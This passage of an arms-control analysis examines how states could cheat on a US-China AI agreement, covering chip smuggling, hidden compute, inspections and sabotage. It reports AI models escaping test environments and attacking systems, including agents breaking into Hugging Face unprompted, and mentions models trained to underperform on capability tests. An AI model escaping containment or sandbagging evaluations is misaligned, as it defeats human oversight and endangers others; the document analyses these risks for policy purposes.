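American export controls on AI chips give some idea of how well a government can control private trade in compute, though they are not an arms control agreement. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that the owner of a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips with false paperwork.

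Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. They estimate that this many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the Texas scheme alone would have amounted to more than 300 times the limit.

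A developer can also rent chips in another country. Controls on exports to China did not stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

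Much of this renting was legal at the time, so it is evidence of a loophole, not of cheating. An AI agreement would have to make cloud companies find out who their customers are and how much compute each one uses across all its suppliers. It would have one advantage over the export controls, because China has no reason to enforce American restrictions aimed at it, but as a signatory it would be obliged to the other members to try to stop smugglers on its own territory.

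### A rogue company or a deniable state project

If a government learns that a company in a rival state is secretly training a forbidden model, it may not know whether the company acted on its own or the rival state is using it as cover. A large project is some evidence of state involvement, since a company would struggle to hide thousands of chips and a large electricity supply from its own government. Official money, military staff and orders that kept police or inspectors away would be stronger evidence.

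A rival's response to a complaint is probably the best evidence of whether its leaders ordered the violation. South Korea eventually let inspectors interview its scientists and seal the equipment. Pakistan, by contrast, never let the IAEA question A. Q. Khan in person after his smuggling network was exposed. In February 2004 Khan said on television that he had acted without the government's authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, though Pakistan kept him under house arrest for years. Khan may have told the truth, but other governments had little reason to believe an account that Pakistan kept them from checking.

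A formal complaint with specific evidence also changes leaders' legal and political position, because they can no longer claim ignorance. If they then let the project continue, the violation becomes deliberate. However, such evidence can expose its source.

The complaining state can demand that the project stop before it knows who ordered it, but it needs a view on this before choosing a penalty. If the accused government really wants to control its companies, the help and dialogue that the managerial view recommends may work better than sanctions. But if states too readily accept the excuse that leaders did not order a violation, governments will learn to cheat through companies.

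Penalties also affect whether a government reports a rogue company that it discovers itself. Suppose a government that hides the breach has a 30 percent chance of being exposed, and would then face a penalty of 10. Its expected penalty is 3, so it has reason to report the breach if the penalty for doing so is 2, but to keep quiet if that penalty is 5. For this reason, the IAEA board's mild treatment of South Korea makes some sense, whatever the politics behind it. An AI agreement could promise in advance a lighter penalty for a government that reports a breach, if it shuts the project down and lets inspectors examine the chips and records and interview the staff.

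## What a state could gain by cheating on an AI agreement

The United States and China spent much of 2026 talking about AI, but they have not yet agreed to a limit that either could break in secret. At a summit in Beijing in May, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Scholars at Fudan University thought the summit mattered because it might lead to sustained dialogue, but they did not expect quick breakthroughs.

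China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments planned another round for November and agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it is not clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

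U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover how each country tests advanced models before releasing them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi had covered only nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again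 in Miami in mid-December.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September arrangements are not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development and have no verification or enforcement. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that helped rivals avoid misunderstanding each other. The promise about human control would also be very hard to check, because most of the evidence about whether a person or a machine made a decision would be inside the armed forces involved.

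### The limits on offer

Proposed AI agreements fall roughly into three kinds. The mildest would require developers to declare large training runs, the computing jobs that produce a new model, and let inspectors check them. A stricter agreement would cap either compute, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, or what a model can do, as in Baker's example of a limit on cyberattack ability. The strictest would halt work on more advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that the campaign group PauseAI wants an international halt, enforced by a treaty that China also signs.

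| Limit | What a violator would hide | What it could hide behind |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | A large run it did not report | Declared runs and ordinary data-centre work |
| Cap on compute or capability | A run or model above the cap | Legal work just below the cap |
| Halt | Any work on more advanced models | Everyday use of existing models |

A halt to AI development leaves the least legal work that could disguise a secret project, but it also makes cheating more rewarding, because even a slow project advances relative to countries that have stopped. If an agreement only requires states to declare their training runs, rivals keep advancing, so a state that hides one run may gain little except surprise.

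Support has recently grown for slowing AI development without stopping it, which some call pacing. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for it by early October 2026. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that such a deal requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. Coe and Vaynman see arms control the same way, so the size of the temptation to cheat matters.

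### What AI is worth to an army or a spy agency

According to Lonergan, the main military uses of AI are to help collect and analyse intelligence, recommend targets, support commanders' decisions, and steer vehicles that find targets for themselves. Armed forces have recently used such tools in Ukraine and the Middle East. AI can also do the routine office work that any large organisation needs.

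Events at the AI companies suggest how useful advanced models could be for cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib report that several powerful unreleased models escaped their closed test environments, reached the internet and attempted attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR found that about 700 agents had taken part. A spy agency would want models that could carry out such attacks if it could direct them. Bessent said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead.

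Governments also act as though AI is very valuable. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place. The United States has given up sales to keep its best chips out of China, and in November it also restricted the remote use of chips abroad.

An agreement would probably leave most of these uses alone, so none of this measures what a state would gain by cheating. A drone that recognises tanks does not need the largest models, and a cap on training would not take away the models that armies already have. A state that cheated would gain only what a more advanced model would add. James Mattis similarly saw no significant advantage in Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, although cruise missiles in general were valuable to Russia.

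Cheating would probably help a state most in tasks where a slightly better system beats a slightly worse one every time. Finding unknown flaws in a rival's network may be one such task, because the side that finds a flaw first can use it or repair it. For office work or sorting photographs, a year-old model may be good enough. A cap on general capability would therefore tempt intelligence agencies to cheat more than it would tempt most parts of an army.

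### A brief lead or a lasting one

The value of a secret lead depends heavily on how long it lasts, and specialists disagree about how long that would be. An essay in Lawfare argues that a lead in AI would be temporary, because weapons invented in one country have always spread to others able to build them, and digital technology is easier to copy. It concludes that competition will continue without a final winner and that a temporary lead will bring only small rewards.

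Goldstein and Salib think the stakes could be much higher. They oppose an AI race, but they accept that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and that the loser might be annihilated if war broke out.

The two positions partly overlap, because the *Lawfare* essay allows one exception, in which the leader uses a temporary advantage to disable its competitor permanently. The nuclear precedent suggests that this is hard to do. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The argument for a lasting lead rests mainly on the possibility that advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, speeds up further research. If it does, the country in front could pull further ahead.

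Coe and Vaynman's model can show how much the disagreement matters. In the earlier worked example, successful cheating was worth 8 in total, equal to an advantage of 0.4 per period forever. This table varies only the size and duration of that advantage.

| Advantage from successful cheating | Total value | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 per period, for 5 periods | 1.8 | None |
| 0.4 per period, for 10 periods | 3.2 | 0.06 |
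| 0.4 per period, for ever | 8 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 per period, for ever | 16 | 0.77 |

If the lead lasts only five periods, the state complies even when nobody is watching, because the other side would end the agreement once the state succeeded and used its new strength. The state would then lose more than the short lead was worth. If the lead is permanent and large, the other side has to catch three out of four periods of secret work to deter cheating.

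A government could be tempted to cheat without being sure that its lead would last. If it sees a one-in-five chance of the outcome in the bottom row and otherwise expects the one in the top row, the required chance of detection is 0.14, compared with zero if it were certain of a short lead.

If losing the race could mean permanent subordination, both states should value an agreement more than the bottom row assumes. Raising the agreement's value from 2 to 4 lowers the detection probability needed from 0.77 to about 0.33. So if AI could be decisive, the temptation to cheat is greater, but both states also have more reason to make a deal and let inspectors in.

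### Why parity mattered

Many earlier agreements rested on a rough balance that modest cheating could not upset. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s, when their nuclear forces were roughly equal. Each had enough missiles to retaliate even if the other had hidden some, so neither had to detect every violation. If one side cheated, the other could also build more missiles to restore the balance, as Ikle described.

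A lasting lead in AI would remove that protection. The cheating state Ikle describes could say "heads you lose, tails we're even" because the other side could always catch up. If the other side can't catch up, a state that cheats successfully doesn't have to worry about its rival's response, and only the risk of being caught early deters it. If the lead is brief, the rival's response can still deter cheating, provided that the injured state has kept enough chips and researchers to restart quickly. A halt that destroyed chips or scattered research teams would slow a restart and so make cheating more attractive.

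The United States is ahead of China, so a limit that froze their present positions would preserve the American lead. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Japan accepted an unequal limit in the Washington treaty, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had, but it later left the treaty system to build what it wanted.

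NIPP (2026) takes a much harsher view of China's position. It claims that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law, and it compares this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War. NIPP adds that China knows it is behind. But a country that is behind gains from slowing the leader even if it complies fully, so China's interest in an agreement is poor evidence that it plans to break one. The Versailles comparison is also weak, because Germany had no say in those limits.

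### How well civilian AI would hide a violation

AI is not among the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe scored. They left out supporting technologies, but expected most of them to fall in the dead zone, being hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Their four tests of distinguishability suggest that AI belongs there:

- Physically, a military model is a file that looks like any other model, and it runs on the same chips.
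- The development path is shared almost to the end. The same general training can produce a customer-service assistant or the basis of a targeting system.
- Deployment reveals little, since a data centre may serve banks and an air force on the same day.
- Conversion can be fast. A state that has built a capable civilian model may need only to copy it and train it a little further on military material.

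AI is also highly integrated. It already has many military and commercial uses, and copying a model costs almost nothing. An inspector who examined a data centre closely enough to rule out forbidden work might see a company's most valuable trade secrets, its customers' data and perhaps military plans. Nuclear inspections carried much less of this risk.

However, this rating applies to AI as a whole, and an agreement could limit only part of it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their research or production, where violations would have been much harder to see. An AI agreement could similarly limit only large training runs, which may be easier to detect because they need very many chips in one place or closely linked.

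An H100 chip needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts of electricity, including its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore draw about 150 megawatts, as much as a city, and would almost certainly be noticed. A cluster of 200 would draw 300 kilowatts, about the same as the secret centrifuge plant that the National Academies thought could pass for an ordinary commercial building.

From outside, a large data centre that is training a forbidden model may look just like one that is answering customers' questions. American officials had the same problem with nuclear plants in 1967.

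A limit on the size of training runs would make inspection easier in one respect. Any run above the limit would be illegal, whether military or civilian, so inspectors would only have to establish how much computing it used. That might reveal less about the model or its owner than determining the run's purpose would.

Research and everyday use are much harder to separate from permitted work. A few dozen people testing a better training method on a small cluster look like any other software team, and an analyst using a legal model to plan a cyberattack looks like any other office worker. If a rule covered these activities, a violator could hide almost perfectly, and closer monitoring would expose much of the economy to inspection. Some clauses of an agreement could therefore be fairly easy to monitor while others are almost impossible.

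### Gains that weapons did not offer

A forbidden AI model could speed up drug research, chip design or the management of state companies, and the gains would continue in peacetime. A secret AI project might eventually pay for itself, whereas a hidden stock of anthrax or missiles brought no income. A government could therefore be tempted to cheat even if it wasn't thinking about war, as the cheaper site at Krasnoyarsk tempted Soviet planners.

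Secrecy limits these gains. A state cannot sell access to a model it denies having, and a sudden run of unexplained discoveries would attract attention. It could use the model in a few trusted laboratories, but that would bring in much less than an open commercial service. The larger economic effect is probably on the agreement itself. Every country that complied would give up some growth, which would make the agreement worth less to all of them, so it would need closer monitoring.

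Another difference is that a fixed limit on compute allows more capable AI over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If, for illustration, these improvements halved the compute needed each year, the 16 chips that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities could do after five years what 512 chips can do today.

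A state that had hidden a few thousand chips when it signed would be able to do more with them each year as AI methods improved, at least until the chips wore out. Hidden missiles, by contrast, become outdated as the other side's defences improve. Two countries that obeyed the same cap could also end up with very different AI capabilities if one had better methods.

Negotiators could lower the cap regularly, but that would forbid smaller training runs, which are easier to hide. They could also restrict research into better methods, as the same draft agreement does, although research is the part of AI that is easiest to hide. A limit on capability would avoid the problem, because it would apply to what a model can do, however much computing was used to train it. But inspectors would need reliable tests, and a government might train a model to do badly on them.

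### The danger to the cheater

The comparison with missiles also fails because an advanced AI system might harm the state that built it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not following an order to do so. A secret military project could lose control of its system in a similar way, and it would have fewer outside experts to notice warning signs. It also could not easily ask other countries for help, because using the new incident channel would mean admitting the violation.

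Biological weapons are a partial precedent. Soviet leaders continued their programme after the deadly leak at Sverdlovsk, and evidently saw such accidents as local. But an AI system that nobody could control might threaten the government itself, and a ruler who would accept dozens of civilian deaths may not accept that risk.

Suppose a government would gain 10 from a forbidden system that it could control and lose 40 from one that it could not. If it puts the risk of losing control at 10 percent, cheating has an expected value of 5. At 20 percent the value is zero, and at 30 percent it is –5. In this example, a government that puts the risk above 20 percent has no reason to cheat, even without inspections.

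Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the party's hold on power as well as to international security. If that concern is sincere, a closed political system could favour compliance here, since the leaders would have more to fear from an AI outside their control. The Chinese account of the September summit did affirm that AI must stay under human control, but a public statement is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept in a secret project.

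The best reply to this hopeful argument is that fear affects where governments set the limit more than it affects the temptation to exceed it. Suppose both sides believe systems become uncontrollable at a capability of 100 on some agreed scale, and they set the cap at 50 to be safe. A state that secretly builds a system at 70 gains a real advantage over a rival held to 50 and, by its own reckoning, takes little risk. If the governments had been less afraid and set the cap at 90, the same state could have gone only slightly past it before reaching the danger. More frightened governments would therefore leave more room to gain by cheating. Schelling's missile example is similar, because a low limit makes a small hidden force more useful.

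The reply is strongest when everyone knows roughly where the danger begins. If nobody does, a system at 70 may already be unsafe, and each step beyond the cap is a gamble. The escapes of 2026 surprised the companies involved, which suggests that the threshold is uncertain. But uncertainty also lets governments disagree about the danger, and the greatest risk to an agreement comes from the member that worries least. In September, Trump cited the American lead as his reason for avoiding new guardrails, so at least one of the two governments apparently feared falling behind more than it feared the technology. A leader who also suspected the other side of cheating would have even less reason to hold back, because the danger would then exist whether or not he joined in.

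## Whether a secret AI project would succeed, be found and be punished

A state that cheated on an AI agreement would probably have to build a better model than its rivals using only the chips it had hidden. The most detailed estimate of its chances is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready.

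The scenario's estimates describe what China could hide from an unusually competent American government. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to the project, explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them. The estimates also assume a deal like Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the chance of such a deal at only 5 to 20 percent in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

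### How many chips a state could hide

Under Plan A, both governments would audit the few companies that design and make AI chips, so that new chips went only to licensed customers. They would also locate existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. Kokotajlo says about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Inspectors would use manufacturers' sales records to look for the rest. The group expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of all chips.

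A supplement to the scenario, quoted by a reader in the comments on AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates how much compute China could hide. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, and both its diversion and America's enforcement were competent, it could secretly hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute when the deal began (an 80 percent confidence range) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation.

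The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group behind the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, has also made a guess. The table compares the estimates with the 200 million H100-equivalents that the AI Futures Project expects to exist at the start of 2029.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents hidden | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, low end | 10,000 | 0.005% |
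| MIRI, high end | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| AI Futures Project, the cheating project in its story | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| AI Futures Project, median before any later detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| AI Futures Project, top of its range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |

MIRI's author says nobody knows the real number. The guess is also not tied to 2029, and the same number of chips would be a larger share of the world's total if governments signed an agreement sooner.

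Chip smuggling gives some idea of whether these figures are plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute and is more than the hidden project has in the AI Futures Project's story. Smuggled chips are also the hardest to locate from sales records.

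However, outsiders estimated this trade without any right to inspect. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found evidence of diverted chips in public documents and trade data, although it thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. An agreement would add inspectors, and Beijing would have a duty to help them. But a government that intended to cheat would not help, and might find the smugglers' networks useful.

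The weakest assumption may be that diversion begins only a year before an agreement. Talks could last longer than that, and a government that expected a deal could start setting chips aside when they began. Other states would then need good information, before anyone signed, about where the chips were. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute that would not depend on Chinese consent.

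### How far a small share would get

In the scenario, the pause begins in 2030, when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence. One reader worked out that the secret Chinese project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, and asked why it needed more than ten years for one year of work. The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives progress, and that the secret project has only 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about half of the world's 200 million had been doing AI research before the pause.

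The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. According to a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. The first row of the table is the group's estimate, and the other rows assume that each further tenfold cut slows the work by the same factor.

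| Hidden project's compute, relative to a leading company before the deal | Time to do one year of that company's work | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 6 years | 3.5 to 8 |
| One thirtieth | 14 years | 6 to 22 |
| One hundredth | 36 years | 12 to 64 |

The same comment gives a hidden project about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then. The authors had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

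The slow pace depends on the hidden project doing most of its own work. Stealing a finished model from a legal data centre might save it years. The scenario assumes that both governments are confident by January 2030 that they can prevent such theft, and that they would stay paused until they were. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The group is less sure how to limit distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a better one.

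Published research would also help the hidden project. RAND estimates that better algorithms have been adding as much as tripling compute would every year. If the rest of the world kept publishing improvements at that rate, a project with a thirtieth of the leaders' compute could make up for the difference in a little over three years. Plan A requires companies to publish their research so that none can hide a dangerous breakthrough. It therefore calls for governments to hold back algorithmic progress, so that legal AI improves mainly through additional chips, which a hidden project cannot copy.

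Hidden chips would also wear out. One reader of the scenario thinks most chips last about five years, though MIRI knows of no good estimate. At that rate, a fourteen-year project would have to replace its chips twice while inspectors were watching chip factories.

A small hidden project could matter more under a halt than under Plan A, where legal AI keeps improving. One of the scenario's authors thinks 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring some after ten years of a halt. A reader who wants governments to dismantle the chip industry replied that the cheater would still need robots and factories to turn a clever AI into military power. In a world without much compute, other states would probably notice the cheater building them.

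Outsiders would not know how far a secret project had got. MIRI discusses a partial remedy, in which an international body runs a closely supervised project with as many chips as it thinks a cheater has. The author has mixed feelings about the idea, because the supervised project could create the danger the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Research that needs few chips

Chip controls do little to stop algorithmic research. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. MIRI reports that about two-thirds needed fewer than 16, the number its draft agreement lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities. Chip controls alone would therefore have blocked only about a third of these advances.

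But a small secret group could collect promising ideas for years without learning which ones work at large scale. According to Scher, AI developers report that many methods work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, and several of the most important advances gave different benefits at different scales. To find out which ideas worked, the group would need many more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

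MIRI's proposal would make it hard to test those ideas on monitored chips. Developers would have to report the code for any training run above 10²² calculations, and inspectors would check it against a list of approved methods. These rules would not stop a state from testing the ideas on its own hidden chips.

Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research, grouped by what they would monitor.

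| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared AI developers | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, signed statements from staff |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training methods and data |
| Spread of dangerous AI | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research out of circulation |

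Scher describes all 28 as candidates and says some are not ready to use. Five of them, such as educating researchers, are not verification in the usual sense. Most of the list applies to declared companies and chips, so the first group would be the main risk to a secret state laboratory.

Some of the eight methods in that group need the suspected state's cooperation. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The closest precedent is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which members have no right to refuse but which no member has ever requested.

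### Who would talk

MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. It guesses that without the top 500, algorithms would improve at only a third of the present rate. Intelligence agencies could watch a group that small, and a secret project would probably need to recruit from it.

A small project would also be easier to keep secret, because fewer people could leak it. In Grimes's model of how secrets leak, a secret that 500 people share for ten years has a 2 to 71 percent chance of exposure, depending on the estimate of how often individuals leak. With 50 people, the range is 0.2 to 12 percent. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. A project would then need fewer scientists who might inform on it, although a large one would still need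 people to build and power its data centres.

No one seems to have compared how likely insiders are to leak in the United States and in China. American researchers can change employers, talk to reporters and go to members of Congress. The American programme that rewards people for reporting securities fraud, which Scher uses as a model, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But much of this openness would disappear if the armed forces ran the project and classified it.

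Informants in China would have fewer places to report a secret project and would face greater risks, so Washington would probably depend more on spies. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will flood other channels with false information and may weaken secure communications. But counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make those sources harder to meet.

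If this is right, China would be more likely to hear of a secret project in an American company than the United States would be to hear of one in China. The United States would therefore have reason to want more inspection than China thought necessary. The two countries' chances of hearing about each other's secret military projects might be closer to equal.

Scher proposes two measures that could narrow the gap. Leaders could publicly declare that joining a secret AI project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. In a partial precedent, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees in 1973 to report activities outside the agency's charter. Companies could also have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. A violator would then need more people to lie, each with a personal reason to fear being caught.

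### Overlapping checks and the fear of spying

Researchers who study verification have identified six largely independent ways to monitor large AI projects. Some rely on security features inside the chips or on separate devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. Much of the technology still needs development. A violator would have to evade all six methods to avoid detection. If the methods were fully independent and each missed half of all violations, about 1.6 percent of violations would go undetected.

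However, checks that depend on the same information can fail together. A device attached to a chip can't reveal anything about a chip that inspectors don't know exists, so the methods that rely on hardware would all miss the same hidden data centre. A secret project may face closer to two or three independent checks than six.

More monitoring can also make the inspected state more afraid of spying, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Better technology can make the trade-off worse if it collects more than the agreement requires. A complete list of data centres would help anyone planning to attack them.

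The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a domestic version of this fear, objecting that Plan A would give governments the technical means to read nearly everything people do with AI. The scenario includes privacy rules, but the critic thinks a government could drop them without giving up the rest of the deal. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan A would still work reasonably well if much more AI use were kept private.

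Scher describes a more limited check, in which an AI system reviews a company's code and inspectors learn only whether the code breaks the rules. This would reduce the risk of espionage if both sides trusted the system. They would need to know that nobody had tampered with it and that it had been given all the code.

### What other states could do

MIRI proposes penalties that escalate from diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions to destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. Sanctions took years to reach Iran, and a state that expected to have a decisive AI system within two years could endure them.

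Cutting off chips would hurt a hidden project more directly, because the project would need replacements. But the United States has not enforced its export controls very strictly. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) finds that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. In 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department let companies that had bought controlled equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice, according to FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, which leaves violators with little to fear. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so a foreign embargo would work only if inspectors could also watch Chinese factories.

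Sabotage could be faster. Under a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states threaten to disrupt any rival project that could give its owner dominance or escape human control. Attacks could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically damaging data centres. Supporters compare the strategy to nuclear deterrence. The need for allies and the need for public evidence were two of the main obstacles to punishing past violators, and a state could carry out such an attack without either.

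But a saboteur has to know where the project is. The threat of sabotage works best against large, visible data centres, and it gives every government a reason to hide even its legal ones. A host government is also less willing to accept inspections if it thinks the inspectors are choosing targets, as Iran now does.

Plan A calls its own version mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the other's data centres but would expect to lose its own in return. The critic points out that the plan offers no procedure for settling disputes short of that destruction. Radar helps nuclear deterrence because it can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but experts might disagree about whether a country had breached an AI agreement. A country whose economy depended less on AI might even start the destruction for unrelated reasons. One author answered that research transparency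 and the mutual threat would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invited others to design better rules.

Mutual destruction of compute could also help a cheater. If the two sides destroyed 99 percent of the 200 million known H100-equivalents but missed a hidden stock of 500,000, that stock's share of the world's compute would rise from 0.25 percent to 20 percent. So the threat of destruction deters a hidden project only if other states can find it.

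The last penalty is open military force. MIRI's author thinks that leaders who really believed superintelligence would kill everyone would be willing to risk retaliation to destroy another country's AI infrastructure. There is no close precedent. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, neither of which had nuclear weapons, but the United States spent years negotiating with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar. An American threat to bomb Chinese data centres, or the reverse, would be less believable than a threat against a country without nuclear weapons, unless both governments already feared AI more than war.

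### When discovery comes too late

Even a successful attack might leave the violator with its trained model. The model is a set of files, perhaps several terabytes, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that anyone with unrestricted access could copy it easily. A government caught after training could hand over its chips, delete the model in front of inspectors and keep another copy. Inspectors could watch the Soviet Union cut up its missiles, but they have no similar way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

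The model would still need chips to run. A copy used to find flaws in a rival's software might be useful on a few chips, while one meant to replace a million researchers would need a great many. Taking the chips away would therefore reduce the gain but not eliminate it. Under Plan A the copy would also lose value as legal models improved, but under a halt it might stay ahead for years.

The knowledge would be even harder to remove. RAND points out that insights about algorithms exist in documents, conversations and people's heads as well as in code, so they are harder to contain than a model. A second attempt could build on what people learned from the first.

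For these reasons, other states need to find a project before it finishes training. If they had a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, they would have a 77 percent chance of finding a fourteen-year project before it finished, but only a 27 percent chance of finding a three-year one. Keeping a cheater short of chips therefore lowers the chance that the project ever works and gives other states longer to find it.

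### What the estimates imply for the choice to cheat

The AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that a secret project has a 10 percent chance of success. If so, Coe and Vaynman's condition implies that a government able to cheat cheaply will still comply unless success is worth more than about ten times as much as the deal.

In the earlier examples, a modest but permanent lead was worth four times as much as the deal, and a large permanent lead eight times as much. A government would comply in both cases. The true incentive to cheat may be even lower, because the 10 percent is the chance of matching top human experts, and under Plan A legal models would already be about that good by the late 2030s.

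The margin is thin for the large lead, though. A government that expected such a lead would cheat if its chance of success were 15 percent, and the group's uncertainty about how much a chip shortage slows research is easily large enough to make that difference.

How long the deal is likely to last matters as much. If a 50 percent chance of collapse halves what the deal is worth to each side, the large permanent lead is worth sixteen times the deal, and a government would cheat even with a 10 percent chance of success. A government that expected only the modest lead would still comply.

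A government that fears the agreement will collapse also has a reason to cheat, even if it has no plan to win. The agreement slows its rival while it lasts, and the hidden project gives it a head start if the agreement ends. The size of that head start depends on how many other chips are left. Under Plan A, both countries would have enormous legal data centres they could switch to research if the deal failed, so a hidden 0.25 percent would add little. If they had destroyed most of their chips, the same hidden stock could put the cheater well ahead. An agreement that destroys chips would therefore need better detection of the ones that remain.

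All of this assumes the government's estimate is roughly accurate. Its scientists might promise faster progress than they can deliver, as Yuri Ovchinnikov may have done when he lobbied for Soviet biological weapons. In most of these examples, a leader who believed a project had a 30 percent chance of success would start it, even if the true figure was 10 percent.
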